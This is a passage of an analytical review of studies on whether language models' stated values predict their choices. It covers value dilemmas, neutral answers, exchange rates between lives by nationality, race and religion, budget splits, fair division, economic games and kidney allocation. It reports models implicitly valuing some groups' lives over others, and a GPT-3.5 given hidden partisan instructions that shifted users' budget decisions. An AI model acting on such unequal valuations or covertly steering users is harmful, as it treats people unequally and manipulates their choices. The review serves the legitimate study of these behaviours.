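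ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For 16 values, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/680. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. That 13-place difference alone lowers the correlation by 169/680, or 0.25. The correlations were −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items often have correlations this far from zero, so the result suggests that the stated rankings didn't predict the rankings in the dilemmas, and it is only weak evidence that the models do the opposite of what they say.

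Some of the mismatch may come from the dilemmas. A choice counts as a win for every value on the chosen side. If the action that protects privacy also tends to be the lawful or cautious one, choices the model made for other reasons will count as wins for privacy. Matched pairs would avoid this problem, but these dilemmas differ in many ways at once.

Still, the revealed rankings correspond to visible differences in how the models behave. Care ranked among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique finds a coded plea for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek reported it to a human overseer, but GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

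The stated rankings were less stable than the revealed ones. Chiu and colleagues measured stability with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.550 for its stated rankings across the five wordings and 0.762 for its revealed rankings across five kinds of setting. GPT-4o scored 0.629 and 0.692. A ranking that changes with the wording can't correlate strongly with anything else, so part of the apparent gap between stated and revealed rankings could be noise from questions on which the model had no stable preference.

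### Permission to answer "equal"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on 24 models with the same 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas. They compared forced choice between two options with *expanded choice*, which adds "equal preference" and "depends". The *neutrality rate* is the share of expanded-choice questions that a model answers with "equal preference" or "depends".

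On the abstract questions, the models declined to rank the two values between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time, and some, such as Qwen-3-8B, mostly answered "depends". The models differed more in the dilemmas. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still usually chose an action, Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" about 70 percent of the time, and the versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma.

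Dilemmas supply many of the details that abstract questions leave out, so the Mistral models' neutral answers to the dilemmas look more like abstention than a response to missing facts, unless the dilemmas also left out facts that mattered. In the abstract questions, "equal" meant that two values deserve the same weight, while in the dilemmas it meant that both actions were equally valid or invalid. A model can consider two actions equally valid and still prefer one.

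To build the rankings, Mahajan and colleagues dropped all the neutral answers. They then compared stated and revealed rankings under three combinations of rules:

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation | Link between correlation and capability (16 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | None found (ρ = −0.2, p = 0.47) |
| Expanded | Forced | Markedly higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | Positive (ρ = 0.58, p = 0.02) |
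| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models | None found (ρ = −0.04, p = 0.88) |

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 to the removal of noise. Under forced choice, a model with no clear preference between justice and respect must still pick one, and that answer counts as much towards the ranking as one that reflects a strong preference. When the model can answer "equal", the remaining answers reflect stronger preferences and predict its choices better.

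This is plausible, but a change in wording may also have helped. The forced-choice baseline reproduced the protocol of Chiu and colleagues, whose questions include "Which is a more important value to you". All five expanded-choice wordings ask what should take priority when two values conflict. The dilemmas are also conflicts, so answers to these questions might better predict choices in them even without a neutral option. Asking the new questions with and without the extra options would separate the two effects.

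Dropping neutral answers also leaves less data. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 abstract questions. At a neutrality rate of 48.2 percent, about 78 of the 150 answers are decisive, but at 90 percent only 15 are, and at 99 percent fewer than two. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models only if their neutrality rate was above 99 percent, so the ranking for a very neutral model could be based on just a few answers.

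The link with capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is suggestive. It appears only when neutral answers are allowed in the abstract questions and forbidden in the dilemmas. In that combination, Pearson's correlation, which uses the actual values instead of ranks, was weaker (0.42, p = 0.11). Three combinations and two kinds of correlation gave six chances to find a link, so the probability of getting at least one p-value as low as 0.02 by luck could be as high as 12 percent. If the link is real, firm statements predict forced choices better in more capable models, but this would not show that neutral statements do too.

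When the dilemmas also allow neutral answers, the low correlations don't show that models contradict themselves. A model that answers "it depends" to every question in both settings is consistent, but its answers give no ranking to correlate. If a model is neutral in 99 percent of the dilemmas, only 30 of the 3,000 contribute to its revealed ranking. Mahajan and colleagues accept that the correlation is unreliable in this situation and recommend measuring neutrality explicitly.

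### What happens to the pairs a model calls equal

Suppose a model says that truthfulness outranks creativity and that care and privacy are equal. The rank correlation tests only the first statement against the model's choices, because it leaves out neutral answers. Care and privacy still get ranks from their comparisons with other values. A correlation of 0.7 could therefore come from a model that chooses care over privacy in half of the dilemmas or from one that chooses privacy every time.

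This case matters most to someone relying on a neutral answer. Mahajan and colleagues have released the models' answers, and two further analyses of that data could address the question.

The more direct one starts by sorting the 120 pairs of values for each model into those it ranked, those it mostly called equal and those for which it mostly said "it depends". For each pair, the researcher then takes the forced-choice dilemmas that set one value against the other. If there are n of these, and the model sides with care over privacy in a share w of them, an estimate of the squared lean is

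(w − 0.5)² − w(1 − w)/(n − 1)

The second term subtracts the imbalance that chance would produce on average. If the model chooses care in 15 of 25 dilemmas, w is 0.6 and the result is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, so there is no evidence of a lean. If it chooses care in 20 of 25, the result is about 0.083, whose square root is 0.29, equivalent to choosing care 79 percent of the time. Averaging over many pairs gives a more reliable figure than any single pair.

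If the average for the "equal" pairs is near zero, the model's neutral answers predict even treatment. If it is about as large as the average for the pairs the model ranked, the model has priorities as strong as the ones it states, despite its neutral answers. "It depends" needs a looser test, because there may be a good reason to favour care in one dilemma and privacy in another. But if privacy wins in nearly all of them, the choice depends little on the details. Most actions involve several values, so the researcher should also control for the other values, for example with a logistic regression.

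The other analysis looks at single dilemmas. A researcher could estimate a ranking of the model's priorities from the dilemmas in which it chose an action even though neutral answers were available, then use that ranking to predict its forced choices in the dilemmas it had called equal. If the predictions are right about half the time, the model is probably breaking ties arbitrarily. If they are right 80 percent of the time, the same priorities also influence its choices in the dilemmas it called equal. To rule out position bias, the researcher would have to present the two actions in both orders.

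### Giving a model its own ranking

If a model's stated ranking doesn't match its choices, a developer could try telling it to follow that ranking. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They defined the 16 values and told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action, then choose the action whose value ranked higher.

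This rarely brought models' choices closer to their stated rankings. A few small models, such as Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, improved modestly, but many models got worse, including the Claude models, which did so consistently. When a model had given mostly neutral answers, the prompt based a strict ranking of 16 values on its few decisive replies, which may have misrepresented its view.

The measure could also make a model that follows the instructed ranking look as if it doesn't. Suppose creativity is last in the ranking but often supports the same action as truthfulness, which is near the top. A model that follows the instructions exactly will choose that action, and creativity will be credited with a win each time. This will raise creativity's Elo rating even though the model never gave it priority. Researchers could estimate how much of the mismatch comes from this by simulating a chooser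 that always follows the instructions and calculating its rank correlation.

Liu and colleagues (2025) got better results with shorter lists in ConflictScope, another test that sets values against each other. According to Mahajan and colleagues, putting a ranking of three values (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) in the system prompt improved the model's agreement with that ranking by about 23 percent, but the improvement was only about 4 percent with six values based on OpenAI's Model Spec. The results with 16 values continue the trend, although the scenarios also differed.

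ConflictScope also shows that the question format can affect which value a model puts first. When models could reply freely instead of picking one of two options, they shifted from "protective" values, such as avoiding harm, towards "personal" ones, such as the user's autonomy. So an evaluator who sees a model put safety first in multiple-choice questions may be wrong about how it will treat a user in conversation. Adding a neutral option would not fix this problem, although it could reveal a hidden tie.

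### Whose lives come first

Few people would object if a model ranked honesty above creativity, but a neutral answer about lives is a moral claim that they count equally, wherever people live. Mazeika and colleagues' results seem to contradict this claim. They estimated exchange rates by making GPT-4o choose between outcomes that saved different numbers of terminally ill people from 11 countries. Its choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Nigerian lives had the highest value, followed by those in Pakistan, India, Brazil and China, while the United States came last, behind Japan and four European countries. In a similar experiment on religion, its choices implied that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives.

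Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model "may deny" preferring one country's people if someone asks it outright. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders and three times over, using both a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle and a four-point scale with no middle option. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.5. On the four-point scale, it valued lives in some countries above lives in others.

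GPT-4o therefore gave a perfectly neutral answer when that option was available, but produced a ranking when it had to choose. Its choices contradict its stated view if "No preference" meant that lives count equally, but not if the model was abstaining. Under either reading, "No preference" did not predict the forced choices.

The size of the preference is much less certain than its direction. The original prompts describe only the people who are saved. When the options also described who would die, in an independent run of the published code, GPT-4o's exchange rate between Japanese and American lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and between atheist and Christian lives from 5.9 to 1.4. Nigeria still ranked above Japan, and Japan above the United States. The original study's lead author has also said that the rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer.

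These results are consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-4o's scores barely changed with the language, punctuation or labels. Those changes left the content of the options the same, whereas the new wording stated what would be lost with each choice. A hospital or relief agency would normally know who goes without treatment, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to how GPT-4o would handle a real shortage. Those rates may not differ reliably from 1.

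In October, the blogger Arctotherium (2025) published a rerun of the exchange-rate experiment on newer models, comparing lives by categories such as race, sex and immigration status. Most models valued the lives of white people, men and agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, less than other lives. Only Grok 4 Fast valued lives close to equally. GPT-5 valued white lives about a twentieth as much as those of other racial groups, which it valued almost equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at about an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. In a further run in November, the rates were also unequal by political affiliation.

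OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer generations of models, so these figures describe late 2025. They are evidence that GPT-4o was not the only model with unequal rates. But because they come only from forced choices, they don't measure how often GPT-5 or Claude would have answered "equal" to the same questions.

One result of the rerun suggests that the rates partly measure reactions to words. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates placed "undocumented immigrants" above every other group in the immigration category but "illegal aliens" second from last, above only ICE agents, although the two terms refer to largely the same people. GPT-5's rates imply a ratio of roughly ten to one between the two terms. These gaps are hard to interpret as views about whose life is worth more, but they could still affect a real allocation if a model gave patients different priority depending on which term their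 records used.

### Do forced choices create the ranking?

Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's unequal valuations may be artefacts of the test. They argue that models largely construct their answers in response to the format, so researchers shouldn't treat a forced ranking as a bias the model already had. Other experiments in the paper support this. In a simulated hiring task, five models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before a rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Having the models rate the letters separately instead of side by side also significantly changed the results on three dimensions, though not exactly the same ones.

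One reply to this criticism is that forced choice doesn't have to produce a ranking. If GPT-4o broke ties at random, or always took the first option, its answers would balance out over both orders, and the 11 countries would have similar scores even on the four-point scale. Their scores differed, so something about the countries influenced the answers. Removing the neutral option may have exposed that influence, but it can't explain why the model favoured some countries over others.

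A neutral option can also distort the results, because a model trained to be reticent can easily follow that training by choosing it. GPT-4o's perfect score on the five-point scale is strong evidence of how it answers when it can stay neutral, but weaker evidence that it would give people from each country the same chance of treatment.

When several patients need the only dose, a forced choice is closer to the real decision than a scale with a midpoint. But allocators can also hold a lottery, use a waiting list or refer the case to a person, and forced-choice questions usually leave these options out.

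There is some evidence that forced choices predict behaviour in other formats, which is the best reason to think they are not purely an artefact. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which one painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the outcome with the highest score from their forced choices more than 60 percent of the time. Chiu and colleagues found that the values behind models' choices in the dilemmas also helped predict unsafe behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test that uses harmful requests. The rise in rank correlation to 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B is further evidence that forced choices are not just noise.

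None of this shows that the exchange rates over lives carry over to other formats. In the museum question, the model still has to pick a single painting, and a model can have firm views about art while reacting to the names of countries by loose association. The ConflictScope results suggest that the order of a model's priorities can also change when its replies are open-ended. The evidence supports treating forced choices as real tendencies that depend partly on the format, but not describing the rates as fixed values that GPT-4o places on people's lives.

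A preference for one nationality might only break ties, or it might outweigh additional lives. A model that uses nationality as a tie-breaker might favour Japan when one person from each country needs treatment, but it would always save the larger group when the numbers differ. A rate of ten to one implies that the model would save one Japanese person over five Americans, which a tie-breaker can't explain. At the lower rate of 1.7, both explanations predict that the model will save two Americans over one Japanese person, so distinguishing them requires larger groups. If the rate stays the same at every quantity, the model should save ten Japanese people over 15 Americans, while a model that uses nationality only to break ties should save the 15 Americans.

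The same comparison can test a neutral answer. If all lives count equally and nothing else differs, saving 15 people is better than saving 10, so a model that holds this view should choose to save the 15. If it answers "No preference" instead, it is either abstaining or ignoring the numbers.

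## How do models divide money and goods?

Money and many goods can be shared equally, whereas someone who can save only one of two groups has to put one first. Researchers have tested how models divide national budgets, collections of objects and sums of cash, but few also asked the models what they valued.

### National budgets

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The system prompt was "You are a public policy expert". The rest of the prompt gave the size of the budget ($390 billion for Spain, $1.2 trillion for Germany), described the country's main problems, such as youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain, and covered 12 areas of spending with 72 sub-categories. The models had to assign percentages that added up to 100 and justify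 each one in a sentence or two. Each model divided each country's budget six times, for a total of 48 budgets.

The models gave pensions an average of 15.3 percent of the budget in Spain and 14.1 percent in Germany. Pensions take 40 to 45 percent of the reference budget, which the researchers built from figures by Eurostat and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The models gave housing 8.7 percent in Spain, more than four times the reference share of about 2 percent. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 percent, while GPT-4o gave them 7.9 percent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed almost the same budget for both countries, but Claude put pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany.

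Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, which focuses more on the housing crisis than on pensions. But the reference budget doesn't cover the same areas as the models' list. The midpoints of its ranges for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing add up to about 94 percent. The models' budgets also had to cover education, justice, the environment, migration and several other areas within the same 100 percent, so they could have matched the reference only by giving those areas almost nothing.

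A fairer comparison uses only the five areas that appear in both budgets and rescales each set of shares to total 100 percent. The table also gives the share each area would get if a model divided the money evenly among the 72 sub-categories.

| Area (number of sub-categories) | Even split | Models' average | Reference midpoint | Models, five areas only | Reference, five areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
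| Pensions (5) | 6.9% | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health (11) | 15.3% | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Employment (7) | 9.7% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing (7) | 9.7% | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Children and family (6) | 8.3% | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Rescaling reduces the models' pension shortfall from a factor of 2.8 to 1.9. It nearly eliminates the shortfalls in health and family spending but increases the excess for housing and employment.

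The excess may come from the list in the prompt rather than from the models' views about housing. Housing has seven of the 72 sub-categories, so an even split would give it 9.7 percent, slightly more than the models gave it. Pensions got more than twice their even share, so the models seem to favour pensions when compared with an even split but neglect them when compared with actual spending.

GPT-4o gave pensions 8 percent of the budget, between the 6.9 percent they would get if all 72 sub-categories received equal shares and the 8.3 percent they would get if all 12 areas did. But it didn't divide everything evenly. In Spain it gave the average health item about 1.7 percent of the budget and the average justice item about 0.4 percent, whereas an even split would have given each item 1.4 percent.

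People also tend to divide money evenly among whatever options they see. Economists call this naive diversification, or the 1/N rule, because each of N options gets 1/N of the money. *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation* (2016) traces evidence of the habit to 1990 experiments on consumer choice. It also describes a conditional version, in which investors drop the assets they find unattractive and split their money equally among the rest. Under either version, the way a list groups its options will affect how a person divides the money. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020), which applies the idea to online comment forms, cites research showing that people give more weight to attributes listed separately than to those grouped under one heading.

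An experimenter could test whether models split money evenly across listed items by dividing pensions into ten sub-categories instead of five and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. A model that splits evenly would raise the pension share from 6.9 to 13 percent, while one with a settled view about pensions would keep that share the same and give each sub-category less. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán used only one list, so their results can't distinguish even splitting from a settled view.

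Their significance tests also make some of the differences between models look more certain than they are. For four models with six budgets each, the statistic they use (Kruskal–Wallis H) can't exceed 23, but they report 49.5 for justice in Spain. A value that high suggests they counted each sub-category as a separate observation, although the lines of one budget depend on each other. Smaller gaps are less certain, but the gap between Claude and GPT-4o on Spanish pensions is clear without a test, since all six of Claude's budgets gave pensions between about 24 and 26 percent.

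Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán had the models divide the money but didn't separately ask them which areas of spending should come first. The models' justifications explain the amounts in a budget and aren't independent statements of their views. The study therefore shows priorities, some of which may come from the list, but it doesn't show a gap between the models' stated views and their allocations.

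A study of people's budget preferences suggests a way to examine those of models. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) asked Israelis for their ideal budget, then had them choose between pairs of budgets that differed from it. Suppose a person would ideally give three ministries 50, 30 and 20 percent, and must choose between 41/30/29 and 43/26/31. The first budget has the smaller total deviation, 18 points against 22. But it gives the first ministry only 82 percent of its ideal amount, while the second budget gives every ministry at least 86 percent.

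None of the five formulas that Amster and colleagues compared consistently predicted most people's choices. Almost 90 percent of participants satisfied a much weaker condition, roughly that they preferred a budget that moved straight towards their ideal. So even a precise stated budget predicts the direction of a person's choices better than it predicts their trade-offs. If a model's choices deviated from its stated ideal in the same way, that alone wouldn't be good evidence of a gap between what it says and what it does.

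A model can also influence a budget when a person makes the final decision. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans acted as mayor and divided funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They then discussed their budget with GPT-3.5, which had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and its bias was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how far a current model's milder leanings would move people.

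### Goods that cannot be split

A budget can be divided at any point, but a house or a piano has to go to someone. In that case "everyone counts equally" may not determine who should get what, as an example from Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrates. Ann values three objects, A, B and C, at 45, 20 and 35. Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. Four standards of fairness or efficiency lead to four different allocations:

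| Standard | Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness: nobody prefers another person's share | A | B | 45 and 40 |
| Equitability: everyone values their own share equally | C | A | 35 and 35 |
| Maximin: the worst-off person does as well as possible | A | B and C | 45 and 65 |
| Highest total value | A and C | B | 80 and 40 |

The envy-free and equitable allocations each leave one object unassigned. If Ann and Ben receive all three objects, at least one of them will prefer the other's share. Someone who believes that Ann and Ben count equally could defend any row of the table, as with doses that differ in cost.

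Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 ten problems that an earlier study had put to people, and asked for the fairest allocation 100 times per problem. People often chose equal outcomes, even when this lowered the total value. The models rarely did unless the allocation was also envy-free, meaning that no one preferred another person's share. In one problem, three people value three objects differently, and there are also five units of money to divide. One way of assigning the objects gives them values of 45, 40 and 45, so giving all the money to the second person makes everyone equal. People proposed this 55 percent of the time, GPT-4o 8 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 2 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never.

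The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna let the models pick from a menu of four or five allocations. GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60 percent of the time in every problem they tested. In one problem, it picked the equal allocation more than 80 percent of the time, though it had earlier proposed it only once in 100 attempts. Claude changed in much the same way. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose the equal allocation, and Gemini usually picked the one with the highest total.

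One explanation is that the models were bad at finding equal allocations. They described a greedy procedure that gives objects one at a time to people who value them highly, which often produces a high total value but rarely equal shares. When Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o to care about minimising inequality, only about 17 percent of its proposals did so, and the other models did worse. If a model can't reliably produce an equal allocation on request, its failure to propose one doesn't show that it prefers unequal allocations.

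Greedy methods can also make it hard to tell where a model's priorities came from. In a run printed in *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), a model ranked several public projects by benefit per unit of cost and funded them in order until the next one would have exceeded the budget. The researchers' baseline algorithm picked the same projects. Since the benefit figures and a simple ranking rule are enough to produce this choice, it is weak evidence of what the model itself values.

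Choosing from a menu doesn't require the models to search for an allocation, so their choices are the better guide to what GPT-4o and Claude consider fair. The allocations they propose themselves are more useful for predicting what they would do as allocators, because a charity that asks a model to distribute donated furniture won't usually supply five finished plans. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models' priorities depend on the task, but they didn't establish a gap between what the models say and do, because they didn't ask which standard the models endorsed. Still, picking the fairest option from a menu is close to stating a view, and GPT-4o rarely proposed the kind of allocation it picked.

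*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, and made the model one of the recipients. In a typical prompt, the model is one of four pirates sharing a treasure worth $236 to it. It receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73, which is more than a quarter of the treasure's value ($59). Some prompts asked whether the share was acceptable, and others let the model keep its share or swap with another pirate.

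The models were stricter than the 150 people who answered the same questions. They usually accepted envy-free shares but were much less willing to accept shares that met only weaker standards. In the swapping version, the models were far more likely than people to make a trade that helped one pirate and hurt none. They almost never gave up value to help someone else, though people sometimes did.

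Han and colleagues also read three models' reasoning. When the models knew what everyone had received and judged whether their own share was acceptable, they tended to compare it with a quarter of the total or check for envy. When they chose whether to keep or swap, they looked at their own gain, so the standard of fairness depended on the question. This difference isn't a say-do gap either, because a pirate can find $73 acceptable and still swap it for $90. Han and colleagues compared a judgment with a choice, but didn't ask the models for a general view of fairness as well.

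### Cash and the dictator game

Splitting money avoids the search problem, because half of $100 is easy to find. In the dictator game, Player A decides how much of a pot to offer Player B. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), used a version in which A keeps the whole pot if B refuses, so a selfish A has no reason to offer anything. Most of the ten open-weight models tested offered close to half in at least some versions of the prompt, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 always offered zero, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

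Cook and colleagues explain the offers with a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If A offers a share p of the pot, the value of the split to A is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share A keeps. The second subtracts a penalty for having more than B, and the third subtracts a penalty for having less. Suppose A offers $30 of $100 and α is 0.8. A keeps 0.70 of the pot and is ahead by 0.40, so the split is worth 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.38 to A. An equal split is worth 0.50, and keeping everything is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. If α were 0.3, keeping everything would be worth 0.70, making it the best choice. A does best by keeping everything when α is below 0.5 and by splitting equally when it is above 0.5.

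Cook and colleagues use α for the penalty for being ahead, which is usually called β. They publish their estimates as logarithms. Converted back, α is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could estimate, and 0.17 for Maverick. The figure they give for people is about 0.42. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives β as 0.2 to 0.3 for people. Both figures for people are below the threshold of 0.5, and most of the models are well above it.

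The formula fits the offers but doesn't show why the models made them. Phi 4's stated reason for offering 40 percent was that people commonly accept offers of around 40 to 50 percent. That is a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if B refuses. In this version, A loses nothing if B refuses, so Phi 4's reason seems to come from research on a different game. Chen and colleagues similarly suggested that models fall back on the phrase "50-50 split".

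The offers also depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1 percent when it advised Player A, but offered about 44 percent when it acted as Player A. Llama 4 Scout's offers changed by a similar amount. An even split in one role therefore doesn't predict an even split in the other, though an adviser who puts the client first may reasonably recommend keeping the money.

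Reframing the game as a currency trade had an even larger effect. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to a buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer refuses, the trader gets the full market value. The trader's payoffs are the same as Player A's in the dictator game, but the models' offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered exactly zero. Cook and colleagues think this works partly because the new story doesn't evoke the research on dictator games. The story also removes the reason to share, since an institutional buyer has no obvious claim to half of a trader's currency, and people give less when the other party is more distant or anonymous.

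The currency version shows that the equal splits depend on the model interpreting the problem as two parties with claims on one pot, though it doesn't prove that the splits were insincere. A model asked to set reorder levels for two warehouses, one serving East and the other West, may not recognise a question of fairness between districts.

Cook and colleagues found that the models preferred equal splits, but that the framing could remove this preference. They sometimes asked the models to explain their offers but never asked them beforehand how a person should divide money, so the experiments don't show a gap between what the models say and what they do.

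### From one-off choices to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether models that share money in one-off choices also share in longer interactions. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each first answered 15 sets of choices about dividing money with a partner or giving some up for an environmental cause. Most of these sets were established tests from economics and psychology. Each model then played three games, lasting one to five rounds, with a scripted partner whose strategy was disclosed in the prompt. In the first game, the players contribute to a public good. In the second, they may lose part of their money if their combined contributions are too small. In the third, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

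Abels and colleagues described both kinds of behaviour with the same formula. Leaving out a constant that sets the scale, the value of an outcome is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure how much the model cares about money, inequality and the environment, and a is the partner's share of the weight on money. At a = 0.5 the model values both players' earnings equally, and at a = 0 it values only its own.

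In the public goods game, suppose each token that a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner. The player therefore loses 0.4 tokens by contributing one, and the partner gains 0.8. If inequality and the environment don't matter, a model should contribute only if a is above 1/3. A model with a = 0.5 should contribute, because the partner gains more than the model loses, while a model with a = 0 should keep the token.

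In the one-off choices, a was about 0.5 for all three models, but it was close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games, and in several cases close to zero. Abels and colleagues checked whether poor planning was the cause by looking at the final round, when there is no future to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted, especially Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

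The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings, which seems to conflict with the strong dislike of inequality that Cook and colleagues found, but the studies tested different models on different choices. With a = 0.5 and no weight on inequality, a model would be indifferent between all splits of a fixed pot. If it still chose 50–50, something outside the formula, such as a norm or a habit, would have to explain the choice. The total changes in many of the one-off choices that Abels and colleagues used, so those choices can separate concern for the total from concern about inequality.

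Instructions about what to value carried over better. When Abels and colleagues assigned the models personas with particular priorities, the estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, but more closely in some games than in others. An instruction to care only about the environment, which set a target weight of 1, produced an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the game with a risk of collective loss but 0.42 in the game with a shared stock.

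The contrast between choices and games could come partly from the wording. A menu of payments to oneself and a partner may look like a test of generosity, while a game with tokens may look like a contest. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so they couldn't measure this effect.

Abels and colleagues compared two sets of choices and didn't ask the models to state their values, so the difference is between two revealed priorities, not a gap between stated values and behavior. It still matters for anyone who relies on stated views, because even a perfect description of a model's one-off choices would mislead a user about what it does in the games.

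### Asking for both

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) had 24 models rate themselves from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism, then choose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 situations. The average rating was 5.65, which he converts to 77.5 percent of the scale. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time, and he concludes that they overestimate their own altruism by about 12 percentage points.

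The two percentages measure different things. A model that answered 6 to every positively worded statement and 2 to every reversed one would score 83 percent without predicting that it would choose the altruistic option in 83 percent of these situations. In one situation, the choice is whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a careful adviser might recommend waiting. The model also rated itself, but its choices were for a friend it was advising.

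Comparing models with each other avoids the problem of scale. If the ratings predict choices, models that rate themselves as more altruistic should choose the altruistic option more often. The correlation was 0.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so the ratings may predict the choices moderately well or not at all. The results for individual models are even less reliable. Andric calls a model overconfident if its self-rating exceeds its share of altruistic choices by more than five percentage points, but changing its answer in one of the 17 situations would move that share by about six points.

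Andric's pilot study is more relevant to neutral answers. It offered three options, "Self", "Balanced" and "Other", and every model chose "Balanced" every time. He dropped the middle option because it made the models indistinguishable. If those models had also said that they balance their own interests with other people's, their stated views would have predicted their choices exactly. In one question in the main experiment, models had to choose whether a friend with $100 should keep all of it or donate all of it, so a model that favored sharing could not choose to split the money.

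## How do models ration medical care?

A donor kidney can't be split, so a doctor with two patients and one kidney has to pick a patient or leave the decision to chance. Most of the studies of money recorded only how models divided it, but in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models both who should get a kidney and what they thought of the reasons for choosing.

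### Responsibility for an illness

Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations. In the scenarios, adapted from earlier studies of people, two patients need a kidney transplant but only one can have it, and the other will probably die within a year. Patient A has no harmful habit, while Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, which may have contributed to the kidney failure.

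In one set of scenarios, Patient A has already been chosen because of Patient B's habit. The models rated Patient B's responsibility for three things on a scale from 1 to 5, and their answers were close to people's:

| Patient B is responsible for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
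| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

In another set, the models had to allocate the kidney themselves, choosing Patient A, Patient B or "decide randomly". This time the prompt said that Patient B had given up the habit, was unlikely to relapse, and had the same prospects of recovery and life expectancy as Patient A.

People gave the kidney to Patient A 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent for models with reasoning and 24.7 percent for models without it. Across all 19 configurations, the models chose to decide randomly in 82.6 percent of answers. The models also rated how unfair it would be for a doctor to decide based on the habit, averaging 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

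Hosseini and colleagues call this pattern the *judgment-consequence gap*. According to the models' answers, Patient B is responsible, but that responsibility should not affect who gets the kidney.

### Which stated view predicts the choice

This isn't a say-do gap, despite its name, because "Patient B is responsible for smoking" is a judgment about the past. It supports giving the kidney to Patient A only if responsibility ought to count when kidneys are scarce, and the models said it shouldn't.

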